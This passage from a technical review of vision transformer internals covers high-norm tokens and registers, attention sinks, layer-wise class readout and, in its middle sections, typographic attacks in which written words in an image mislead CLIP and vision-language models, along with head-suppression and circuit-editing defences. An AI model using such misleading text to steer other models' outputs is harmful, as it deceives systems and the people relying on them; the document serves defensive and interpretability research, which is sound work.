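For example, if a register neuron has activations of 0, 9, 1 and 0 at four patches, all four become 0 and the added token receives 9. Later layers then treat this token, called a test-time register, much as they treated the high-norm patches. A probe on this token in DINOv2-Large reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on the original high-norm patches.

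The next table compares the repaired models with unedited ones and with a DINOv2-Large trained with registers. No OpenCLIP model trained with registers was publicly available.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation (%) | Depth error (m) | Object discovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2 |
| DINOv2, test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8 |
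| OpenCLIP | 77.4 | 40.2 | 0.603 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 77.5 | 40.3 | 0.595 | 30.9 |

Without any training, the repair matches trained registers on segmentation for DINOv2 and comes within three points of them on object discovery. For OpenCLIP, it barely changes these scores, just as trained registers brought no clear benefit in 2023. However, it does clean up OpenCLIP's attention maps. When these maps are used directly to separate objects from the background, the repair raises the average overlap with the true regions from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowers the share of correctly classified pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%.

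Applying the repair to the vision encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model, left its average score on eight benchmarks at 46.2 but removed the language model's stray attention to background patches. The attention map therefore became more useful for seeing which part of the picture an answer relied on.

### Why deleting the activations fails

Setting the register neurons to zero without adding a token would be a simpler repair, but in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 it lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. The rest of the network depends on the long vectors, even though they look like a defect in the attention maps.

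The softmax in attention helps to explain this dependence, because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to add to a token. Suppose that, in such a case, 196 patches each have a score of 0, and one high-norm token has a score of 10 and a value vector of zero. The high-norm token receives about 99% of the weight, so the head adds almost nothing. Without that token, the 196 patches share all the weight, and the head adds an unwanted average of the whole image, which is about 113 times as large as its previous output.

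In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found heads of this kind in pretrained ViTs, as well as heads that use a high-attention token to add the same substantial vector to many other tokens. The two kinds look alike in an attention map, so the researchers told them apart by changing the token's value vector. In the first kind, setting the value to zero changed little, but preventing attention to the token did considerable damage. In the second kind, setting the value to zero changed the later representations. Replacing it with the value of the corresponding token from another image had a much smaller effect, so most of the shared vector seems to be the same for every image.

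Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They set the register neurons to zero but gave every head one fixed extra key and value, averaged from those of the test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, although the model had no high-norm vectors and the extra key and value contained nothing about the current image. Even if a probe can read the image's class from a high-norm token, OpenCLIP doesn't seem to need that information for this task, only somewhere for attention to go.

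### Covering misleading text

Moving high-norm activations onto a patch erases much of what the patch contains. This can be used to hide text from CLIP, which can misclassify an object with another object's name written on it because some of its attention heads respond to text. Jiang and colleagues used text recognition software to find the largest piece of writing in each of about 1,000 such images, then moved the high-norm activations onto the patches containing it.

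Editing about 0.02% of the neurons reduced the share of images that the model classified by the written word from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text with its average colour reduced it to 7.6%, so the edit is no better as a defence, and both methods need a separate way to find the text first. The result is more useful as evidence about the mechanism, because the edit hides the content of chosen patches from the rest of the model. This supports the earlier finding that high-norm tokens lose their local information.

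### Which claims held up in 2026

Darcet and colleagues based most of their detailed analysis on one model, the giant DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (March 2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the tests on a wider range of models, including two hierarchical designs, Swin and PVT, which shrink the grid of patches as depth increases. In every model, they classed the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm. This makes the models easy to compare, but it also labels some tokens high-norm in models that have no distinct group of them.

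| Model | Class from ordinary token (%) | Class from high-norm token (%) | Position from ordinary token (%) | Position from high-norm token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 50.0 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 59.2 | 69.5 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 69.2 | 79.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| DINOv2 Small | 55.6 | 57.0 | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| Swin Small | 74.1 | 76.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 100.0 |

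The results support the claim that high-norm tokens hold global information in the plain ViTs that have them, which are the first three models in the table. In these models, high-norm tokens also tend to lie on redundant patches, as Darcet and colleagues found. The loss of local information is clear for pixels, which were harder to reconstruct from high-norm tokens in all the plain ViTs. It is less clear for position, which is hard to recover from OpenCLIP and DeiT-III tokens whether or not their norm is high.

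Neither pattern carries over reliably to hierarchical models. In PVT-b2, the high-norm tokens are worse for classification, and a probe can predict their position perfectly, though this could simply mean that they always appear in the same place. In Swin, the high-norm tokens allow slightly better pixel reconstruction than ordinary tokens do.

Model size is a poor predictor of long vectors. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, and OpenCLIP Base had longer ones than the much larger OpenCLIP Huge. DINOv2 Small and Base had none. The threshold at the Large size therefore applies to the DINOv2 family, not ViTs in general. Darcet and colleagues had themselves noticed artefacts in the Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III.

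Baxevanakis and colleagues also argue that not every bright spot in an attention map is a high-norm token. In DINOv2-Large, they saw bright spots where the output vectors had ordinary lengths. Part of this mismatch may come from measuring length only at the last layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the longest vectors in this model shrink in the last layer, so they identified them one layer earlier. But the distinction matters in other models too, since *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025), which adds registers to already trained models through a short extra training phase, reports artefact tokens with unusually short vectors.

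Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean the attention maps of the giant DINOv2. They could obtain models with registers only for the DINOv2 family. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) also found artefacts in the average attention maps of DeiT-III, CLIP and DINOv2, and clearer maps in DINOv2 with registers. With registers, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points at every DINOv2 size. It rose by 0.5 points even in the Small model, which has no long vectors to remove, so the gain isn't good evidence that removing them helps classification.

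### What do the registers hold?

In October 2026, Varma, Rufail and colleagues argued in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* that registers do a different job from high-norm patches, rather than merely replacing them. They trained sparse autoencoders on tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2 Small, with and without registers, and had a vision-language model describe the image patches that most strongly activated each feature. The descriptions for register features were mostly of objects and other high-level concepts, whereas those for high-norm token features were of background and texture. The researchers therefore call the high-norm tokens a "texture sink".

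Removing the five strongest register features from each image lowered the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the long tokens. Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times more important for keeping the representation stable.

DINOv2 Small is a poor choice of model for this comparison because it has no true high-norm tokens, according to both Darcet et al. and Baxevanakis et al. Varma et al. selected the 2.37% of its patch tokens with the largest norms, but these are probably just the upper end of an ordinary range. The descriptions are also weak evidence of what the tokens encode. High-norm tokens usually lie on plain background, so a description of the patches will include background and texture even if the tokens hold information about the whole image.

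Removing the five weakest features from the registers caused almost the same drop, 47.05%, as removing the strongest, so the large drop doesn't show that the strongest features matter. Varma and colleagues suggest that any sufficiently strong disturbance of the registers triggers a general failure. The method itself may also cause part of the drop, because it replaces each token with the autoencoder's reconstruction. For registers, the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction was only about 0.63 even with no features removed.

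Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, had already shown how much depends on the replacement. They changed all four registers after every layer in the Small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, and then tested the frozen features:

| Registers replaced with | DINOv2, ImageNet (%) | DINOv2, segmentation (%) | DINOv3, ImageNet (%) | DINOv3, segmentation (%) |
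|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Their average over many images | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Replacing the registers with zeros disrupts the later layers, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything they received in training. The model works as well as before with registers from a different image. For these tasks, the small models therefore need registers, but not the image-specific information in them. The Base versions gave the same result.

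Two results on the same DINOv2 model are hard to reconcile. When Varma and colleagues replaced two registers with averages, the similarity of the representation fell by about 0.50. When Parodi and colleagues replaced all four, the patch tokens kept a similarity of 0.96 to the originals. The two groups may have computed or inserted the averages differently. Parodi and colleagues' result is more informative because they used a separate average for each layer and report the effect on actual tasks.

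Larger models may depend more on what the registers contain. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) measured which tokens the CLS token of DINOv2 attends to in the last layer. It attends mainly to patches in the Small and Base models, but much more to registers in the Large and giant models. When they restricted the CLS token to attending to only one kind of token, the giant model's output was closer to normal with registers alone than with patches alone.

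The giant model's attention map looks clean, but it shows only the attention to patches, which contribute little to the final result. For one example image, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 to the attention layer's full output. The map highlighted the object but didn't show where the model's global description came from, which undermines one of the main reasons for adding registers.

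Lappe and Giese also explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether high-norm tokens differ between images. In the giant model, the register with the largest norm appears constant because a few dimensions with very large values dominate its cosine similarity between images, which is 0.9989. The layer's normalisation step scales those dimensions down before attention, so the smaller, image-dependent part can still have an effect.

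### Repairing the source or the last layer

In 2024, Nakamura and colleagues tried a different repair, suppressing the artefacts only in the attention of the last layer. It is easy to apply and improved the grouping of similar images. But in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, five more layers follow the jump in layer 6. By the start of the last layer, the affected patches have lost much of their own content, which the repair can't restore, and other tokens have been drawing information from them for several layers.

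The repair by Jiang and colleagues acts before the damage spreads, and the better segmentation and object discovery in DINOv2 suggest that the patch features themselves improve. Their experiments compare the repair with unedited models and trained registers but not with last-layer editing, so the size of its advantage over that method is unknown. Zeroing the right neurons failed because the long vectors also served a necessary function. The repair succeeded only once the added token, or a fixed key and value, took over that function.

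The neurons may not be the ultimate source of the long vectors. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the vectors are a late effect of behaviour the model learns at the start of training. Image-level labels don't indicate which patches matter, and unrestricted attention lets the many background patches absorb information about the object. The CLS token can then draw on the background instead of the object.

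The score is the share of images in which the patch most similar to the CLS token lies inside the box around the object. It was 68.4% for a ResNet but only 42.7% for a supervised ViT. Adding registers removed the long vectors but left the score at 41.5%. The original DINO ViT has no long vectors, yet it scored only about 45%. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8%, which supports the paper's explanation, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

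Their own remedy changes how the model forms the CLS token during training. For each dimension of the vector, it averages only the patches whose values change least under a smoothing filter, since these tend to lie on the object. The supervised ViT's score rose to 55.1%, and DINO's rose from 44.5% to 69.7%. The long vectors disappeared as well, although the method doesn't target them. In a CLIP-style model, ImageNet accuracy was 56.2% with this method and 55.8% with ordinary attention pooling, so accuracy didn't fall as it had with the small windows. Unlike the test-time register, the method requires retraining the model.

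## Text in an image that overrides what the image shows

Patches containing text can mislead a CLS token, as background patches can. If someone sticks a note with the word "goose" on a picture of a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. Goh and colleagues described this failure in 2021, and researchers now call such images typographic attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26% accuracy on SCAM, the largest collection of real-world examples.

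CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest. Reading text in images probably helps CLIP during training, because a caption may repeat a shop sign or book title in the picture. But CLIP can misclassify an image when a written word affects the image's vector more than the object does. Researchers have looked for the layers and attention heads that carry information about the word into the CLS token, so that they can fix this without retraining the model.

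### When the word reaches the CLS token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each ImageNet-100 image. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the CLS token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word.

The word probe does badly in the first half of the network, then improves sharply in the second half and exceeds 99% accuracy at the last layer of every model. The object probe improves gradually throughout the network, so apparently the word doesn't erase the object from the CLS token but has more influence than the object on the comparison with captions.

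Probes applied to the token before and after the two parts of each layer showed that attention consistently made both the object and the word easier to read, while the MLPs tended to make them harder. In ViT-B, attention also tended to increase the number of independent directions needed to describe 95% of the variation in the CLS token, and the MLPs tended to reduce it. This pattern was clearest in layers 3 to 7, counting from 0, and did not hold near the final layer.

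Hufe and colleagues suggest that the MLPs compress or discard information. The MLPs could instead be changing it into a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, the search can focus on attention heads, because only they can move information about a word from the patches to the CLS token.

### Scoring heads by their attention to text

To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contained little writing of their own. The typographic attention score measures how much of the CLS token's attention to patches goes to the patches with text:

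$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t\in \text{text}(x)} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the weight that head $i$ in layer $\ell$ gives to patch $t$ of image $x$ when it updates the CLS token. Both inner sums leave out the CLS token's attention to itself. Dividing the score by the number of images gives an average between 0 and 1 and doesn't change the ranking of the heads.

Take an invented head and two images of a cat, each with only four patches:

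| Image | CLS token | Ear | Face | Left half of word | Right half of word | Share on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.70 |

The head's average score is 0.725. Both images contribute almost equally to this average, although the text receives more than six times as much weight in the first image as in the second. A high score therefore means that when the head attends to patches, it attends more to those with text, but not that it copies much from the patches.

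The text is always at the bottom of the image, so a head that attends to the bottom of every image also scores high, whether or not it responds to writing. A high score therefore shows only that a head might respond to writing.

In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, score more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe starts to improve rapidly only after the layers that contain these heads.

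### Choosing which heads to remove

Removing a head here means setting its contribution to the CLS token to zero. The head continues to update the patch tokens as before. The selection algorithm works as follows:

1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Remove the next head on the list, together with those already chosen.
3. If accuracy on images with added text doesn't improve, put the head back and try the next one. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
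4. If accuracy on ordinary images is now at least one point below that of the original model, put the head back and stop. Otherwise, keep the head out and return to step 2.

Suppose the original model classifies 75.0% of ordinary images correctly, and 74.2% after three heads are removed. If removing a fourth improves accuracy on images with added text but lowers ordinary accuracy to 73.9%, the total loss is 1.1 points and the search ends, even if a head further down the list would have helped without lowering ordinary accuracy. The method doesn't train the model, but it needs labelled images for both accuracy tests.

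The table shows results on ImageNet-100. For the "blurred" column, the researchers used text recognition software to find and blur the writing, without changing the model. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model had to identify the word in a picture from a short list of options.

| Model | Heads removed | Added text, original model (%) | Added text, heads removed (%) | Added text, blurred (%) | Ordinary images, change after removal (points) | Reading, change after removal (points) |
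|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | +0.6 | −30.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | −0.2 | −30.3 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | −0.3 | −12.2 |
| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | −0.7 | −13.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | −0.3 | −20.4 |

The largest gain is 22.06 points, in ViT-g. Hufe and colleagues report removing at most 10.1% of a model's heads, in ViT-L. Their totals imply 12 heads in every layer, but ViT-L has 16, so the 29 heads they removed from it are closer to 7.6%.

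The repair also works on photographs of real notes, raising accuracy by 11.9 to 16.6 points on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attacks. But accuracy on ordinary images can fall by more than one point on datasets that the algorithm didn't monitor. ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft models and 1.2 on types of food.

Blurring the text gave better results at every model size and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points, so it is the stronger defence if running text recognition on every image is practical. The edit to register neurons that hides text from CLIP also requires text recognition on every image. Removing heads adds no work after the search and also provides evidence about how the failure happens.

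### Moving attention back to the CLS token

The head with the highest score in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6, seems to attend to patches mainly when the image contains text. Its total attention to patches was higher on images with added text, and this total alone separated them from the originals with an AUC of 0.887. Many of the original images with high totals turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices. When an image has no text, the head puts more of its attention on the CLS token, much as other heads attend to high-norm tokens when their output would add nothing useful.

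This behaviour allows a causal test. In the chosen heads, Hufe and colleagues set the CLS token's attention to itself to a fixed value $\alpha$ and let the patches share the rest in their original proportions:

$$A' = \Big[\,\alpha,\ \ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_1}{\sum_t A_t},\ \ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_2}{\sum_t A_t},\ \dots\Big]$$

In the first invented image, raising $\alpha$ from 0.40 to 0.80 cuts the weight on the text from 0.45 to 0.15. In the real models, a higher $\alpha$ weakened the attack and a lower $\alpha$ strengthened it. (One figure caption in the paper describes the opposite effect, but the equation and the main text agree on this direction.)

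Because the test can strengthen the effect as well as weaken it, it is better evidence than removal alone that these heads pass on the word. But it reduces attention to every patch, so it can't by itself rule out that other content from the patches matters too. The small losses on ordinary images suggest that the heads carry little else that the classifier needs.

### Skin lesions and the cost of not reading

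Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. On one melanoma dataset, a misleading diagnosis written on the images lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the selected heads restored it to 81.4%. On HAM10k, where the model chooses among seven diagnoses, the added text lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and removing the heads raised it only to 24.4%. On the unaltered images, removing the heads improved accuracy in three of the four datasets.

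Removing the heads also makes models worse at reading, which matters little for classifying skin lesions but more for other tasks. In the word-reading test, ViT-B's score fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and losses across all models and two lengths of word list ranged from about 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the altered models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. The three largest models could still identify more than half of the words on the short list, so text must also reach the CLS token by routes other than the removed heads.

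The repair also leaves the text in the patch tokens, which vision-language models often pass to the language model. We don't know how well the repair withstands an attacker who tries to get around it. Such an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, although the researchers consider a test of this infeasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written text.

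### Finding the heads with less supervision

Two later methods, both from the same group, avoid the labelled search. Liu, Ye and colleagues (July 2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, take into account what a head copies as well as where it attends. Let $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$ be the head's output for the CLS token, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. For a random direction $u$, they calculate how much the output along $u$ would grow if the head attended slightly more to patch $j$:

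$$\frac{\partial\,(o\cdot u)}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(v_j - o)\cdot u$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention score before the softmax. They keep only positive values and average them separately over the patches with text, $m_{\text{text}}$, and without it, $m_{\text{other}}$. The normalised score is

$$\mathrm{nTAS} = \frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}}+m_{\text{other}}}$$

A patch with a high attention weight adds nothing to the score if its value vector equals the head's output. The score compares averages per patch, so it doesn't rise merely because the text covers a larger area. The researchers average the score over many random directions and, by default, select heads that score at least one standard deviation above their layer's mean.

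Liu and colleagues compare the random directions to lottery tickets, a few of which will happen to match a concept such as text. The averaging suggests a simpler explanation, because the average positive value of $(v_j-o)\cdot u$ over random directions is proportional to the length of $v_j-o$. The score therefore roughly measures how much a head attends to patches whose values differ from its usual output, and it can work even if no direction matches "text". This would also explain why changing the random directions gave a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points on RTA-100.

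The selection needs 1,280 unlabelled images with text added at known positions. It took 7.5 seconds for ViT-B/16. The search by Hufe and colleagues took about an hour, but it used the full training set and ran on a different processor.

The November method, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaces the random directions with learned features. The researchers train an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder for each head. They then select heads using either the same text score or a "clarity score" that needs no added text. The clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate a feature most strongly. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because it responds to similar pictures, while a feature for writing scores low because it may respond to pictures as different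 as a camera lens, a book and a poster.

The clarity score is less reliable when the text in the images used for scoring has little variety. When the researchers added words from a list of only five, the correlation between a head's score and the benefit of suppressing it fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. CLIP places images with the same word close together, so when words repeat often, a text feature looks as coherent as a feature for cats. Computing the similarities with DINOv2, which was not trained on captions, avoided the problem.

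Both methods then set $\alpha$ to 1 in the selected heads, so the CLS token no longer attends to any patch there, including patches without text. Liu and colleagues tried acting on individual patches, using one average text direction per head, but this failed to restore accuracy because different features responded to different words. Their more selective version suppresses a whole head, but only if the head's contribution to the CLS token is unusually large compared with its contributions on text-free images.

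The table gives averages over five OpenCLIP models. The "realistic text" images are ImageNet pictures to which an image-editing model added neon signs, speech balloons, billboards and similar writing. The results for Hufe and colleagues' method are from the November paper's own run.

| Method | RTA-100 (%) | Realistic text (%) | Ordinary ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
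| Hufe and colleagues | 66.1 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| July, random directions | 71.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| November, text score | 70.8 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| November, clarity score | 69.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| November, text score, selective | 69.4 | 76.2 | 81.2 |
| November, clarity score, selective | 67.7 | 74.8 | 81.4 |

Both new methods improve on the labelled search, but the trained features do no better than random directions. The averages also don't show that the clarity score led to a loss of 3.3 points on ordinary images in ViT-bigG. Selective suppression reduced this loss to 0.4 points but gave up some protection on RTA-100. Selective suppression isn't fully label-free, because the researchers chose its threshold by accuracy on attacked images.

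The November paper reports even larger gains, up to 46.9 points, on a small set of photographs with sticky notes. Its comparison with other methods is less reliable on this set because, judging by the percentages, the researchers scored their own method on 160 images and the competing methods on 180.

Control tests support the choice of heads. When Liu and colleagues suppressed the same number of randomly chosen heads in the late layers, accuracy on images with text changed by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Another test showed that the chosen heads respond to the look of writing rather than its meaning. Scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, with a correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, plain or blank borders also predicted fairly well which heads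 were worth suppressing, so some of its "text" heads may simply attend to the image's edges.

Neither paper measures how much reading ability the models lose. The methods suppress heads that respond to writing, so they seem likely to cause a loss similar to the one Hufe and colleagues found.

The gains in vision-language models are much smaller. Many of these models have no CLS token, so the researchers set the selected heads to zero for all tokens. In the July study, average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose from 70.1% to 71.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 48.2% to 49.8% in Gemma-3-12B, but hardly changed in InternVL3.5. The November study added a control for Gemma-3-12B in which random heads were removed instead. On the easy questions, accuracy was 50.7% with no heads removed, 51.7% with the selected heads removed and 51.8% with random heads removed. Removing the selected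 heads worked better than removing random ones only on the hardest questions, by 0.9 points, so most of this small improvement isn't evidence that the method found the right heads.

### Tracing the connections between components

A list of heads doesn't show where their information comes from or which later components use it. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. They treat each path from one component's output to a later component's input as a separate connection, since every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream.

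Their method, Vi-CD, needs two versions of each image. To find the circuit for a class such as "zebra", they pair the photograph $x$ with a version $\tilde x$ in which software has replaced the zebra with background. If $r_u$ is the output of component $u$, a later component $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\,i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for connections in the circuit and 0 for the rest. The method starts with all connections and tests them one after another. If switching a connection to the zebra-free version barely changes the "zebra" score, that connection leaves the circuit.

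In a supervised ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy on the target class. This test is lenient because every test image shows the target class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would pass. However, combined circuits for two classes could tell the classes apart, which a constant prediction couldn't do. Repeated searches for the same class found different circuits, which shared about 60 to 80% of the connections found in either one. Connections from attention heads were the least stable.

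For typographic attacks, Żukowska and colleagues paired an image that contained a misleading word with the same image without it. The circuit then consists of the connections that produce the wrong answer. They did this in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 for 13 words that often fooled the model, such as "orange" and "church". At each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between activations with and without the word to get a direction $v_p$ for each patch position $p$. They then weakened that direction in the component's output $h_p$:

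$$h'_p = h_p - \gamma\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h_p\cdot v_p}{\lVert v_p\rVert^2}\right)v_p$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. In the results below, "attack success" is the share of images that the model classifies by the written word.

| Text in the image | Attack success, before and after (%) | Accuracy with text, before and after (%) | Accuracy on ordinary images, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
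| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The fall in attack success partly reflects the researchers' choice to report results at the strength that reduces it by 90%, so the other columns are more informative. With large or small words, the model recovers about two thirds of the accuracy it had lost and loses less than 1.5 points on ordinary images. For text along the border, that loss rises to 7.2 points. Changing the same number of connections outside the circuit didn't reduce attack success until the model's overall accuracy had collapsed. But the experiments don't show whether changing the circuit for "orange" also protects against "church", and a defender rarely knows the word in advance.

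Żukowska and colleagues found that changing only the connections into early layers weakened the attack considerably, but Hufe and colleagues place the problem in the second half of the network. The results are compatible because Hufe and colleagues looked for where the word reaches the CLS token. The circuit edits by Żukowska and colleagues also alter the patch tokens, so they can remove traces of the letters before any later head copies them.

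The heads identified also depend on which layers researchers examine. Hufe and colleagues' highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6. The July method examined only the last fifth of the layers, yet it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on images with realistic text from 54.6% to 74.2%, compared with 73.5% for Hufe and colleagues' selection. Blocking the word shortly before the output can therefore work as well as blocking it where a head first picks it up.

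## Wrong labels that earlier layers could have corrected

Most misclassifications, such as mistaking a volleyball for a basketball, have no visible cause like a misleading word. For these errors, researchers have looked for the layer at which the wrong label becomes fixed, and for earlier layers from which they could still read the correct one.

### Following the correct class through the layers

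The classifier of a supervised ViT has one vector for each class, and a class's score is the dot product of its vector with the final CLS token. Tokens have the same length at every layer, so the same class vectors can score any of them. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, used this to follow the rank of the correct class through the network. Let $E$ hold the vectors of $C$ classes, one per row, and let $x_i^{\ell}$ be token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The class scores are $E x_i^{\ell}$. If the correct class is at position $k$ when the scores run from highest to lowest, counting from 0, its identifiability is

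$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{C}$$

Take an invented classifier with the class vectors (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, 1) for fox, and a photograph of a cat:

| After layer | CLS token | Cat score | Dog score | Fox score | Position of "cat" | Identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 8 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |

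The model answers "fox", although the same class vectors would have given "cat" if applied after layer 8. Between layer 8 and the final answer, the fox score overtook the cat score, which didn't fall.

Average identifiability can be high even when accuracy is very low. *Lab Note*, a January 2026 post about CLS tokens, repeated the measurement on a ViT-B/16 and found about 95% identifiability at layer 5 but only about 10% accuracy. With 1,000 classes, 95% identifiability means the correct class ranks around 50th.

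Vilas and colleagues applied the class vectors of seven ViTs to their patch tokens, although training had applied these vectors only to the final output. After the last layer of ViT-B/32, the correct class scored highest for 60.73% of the patch tokens. In all the ImageNet models, the share of images with at least one such token was higher than the model's accuracy, so the correct class scored highest for at least one patch token in some misclassified images. This test is lenient because an image has dozens of patches and only one needs to match the correct class.

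The patches acquire this information from one another. When the researchers blocked attention between different patches in ViT-B/32, the share fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, but blocking attention between patches and the CLS token left it unchanged. Background patches also came to represent the class. After the researchers removed the object's patches from the input, the correct class still scored highest for 38.68% of the background patches, down from 56.24%. A model that relies on typical surroundings in this way may misclassify an object in an unusual setting.

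Attention and MLPs raise the correct class's score at different depths. Attention did so more often than chance in at least part of each network, especially for the CLS token. The MLPs did so mainly just before the last layer, where some of their output weights closely resemble class vectors. Misclassified images also differed most clearly from correctly classified ones at this depth. In six of the seven models, the most active MLP neurons pushed fewer tokens towards the correct class when the model got the image wrong. But the MLPs may only be responding to tokens that were already misleading, so this difference doesn't prove that the error starts there.

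### Early labels that don't affect the answer

A separate probe for each layer can find class information that the final class vectors miss. *Lab Note* trained such probes on the CLS tokens of five Base-size models and found that the label became gradually easier to read with depth. It also shuffled the CLS tokens among 128 images at one layer and then ran the remaining layers, so a cat's patches might be paired with a bus's CLS token. Accuracy changed only when the tokens were shuffled in the last layers.

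The later layers evidently rebuild the CLS token from the patches. This agrees with Raghu and colleagues, who found that the CLS token receives small updates in the first half of the network and large ones in the second. Huang and Chang saw the same gap in their counting model, where the count could be read from the CLS token at layers well before those where swapping the token changed the answer.

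Some of the five models don't rely on the CLS token alone for their output. For DINOv2 and DeiT, the post therefore repeated the test with the other sources switched off, and shuffling at the last layer then reduced accuracy to chance, as expected. The CLIP version classified images from the average of their patch tokens, so its result is weak evidence of when a model starts to use the CLS token. Average accuracy could also hide an effect on a few borderline images, which matter most for studying errors.

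If a probe at layer 5 correctly labels an image that the model misclassifies, an added classifier could use the information at that layer. The probe's success doesn't necessarily mean that the model computed the right label and then discarded it.

### How many errors did some earlier layer get right?

Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, measured how much there is to recover. They froze a 12-layer DINOv2 ViT-B and trained a small MLP on the CLS token of each layer, separately for 16 datasets. Their recovery rate is the share of the last-layer probe's errors that at least one earlier probe gets right:

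$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{a_{\text{oracle}} - a_{12}}{100 - a_{12}}$$

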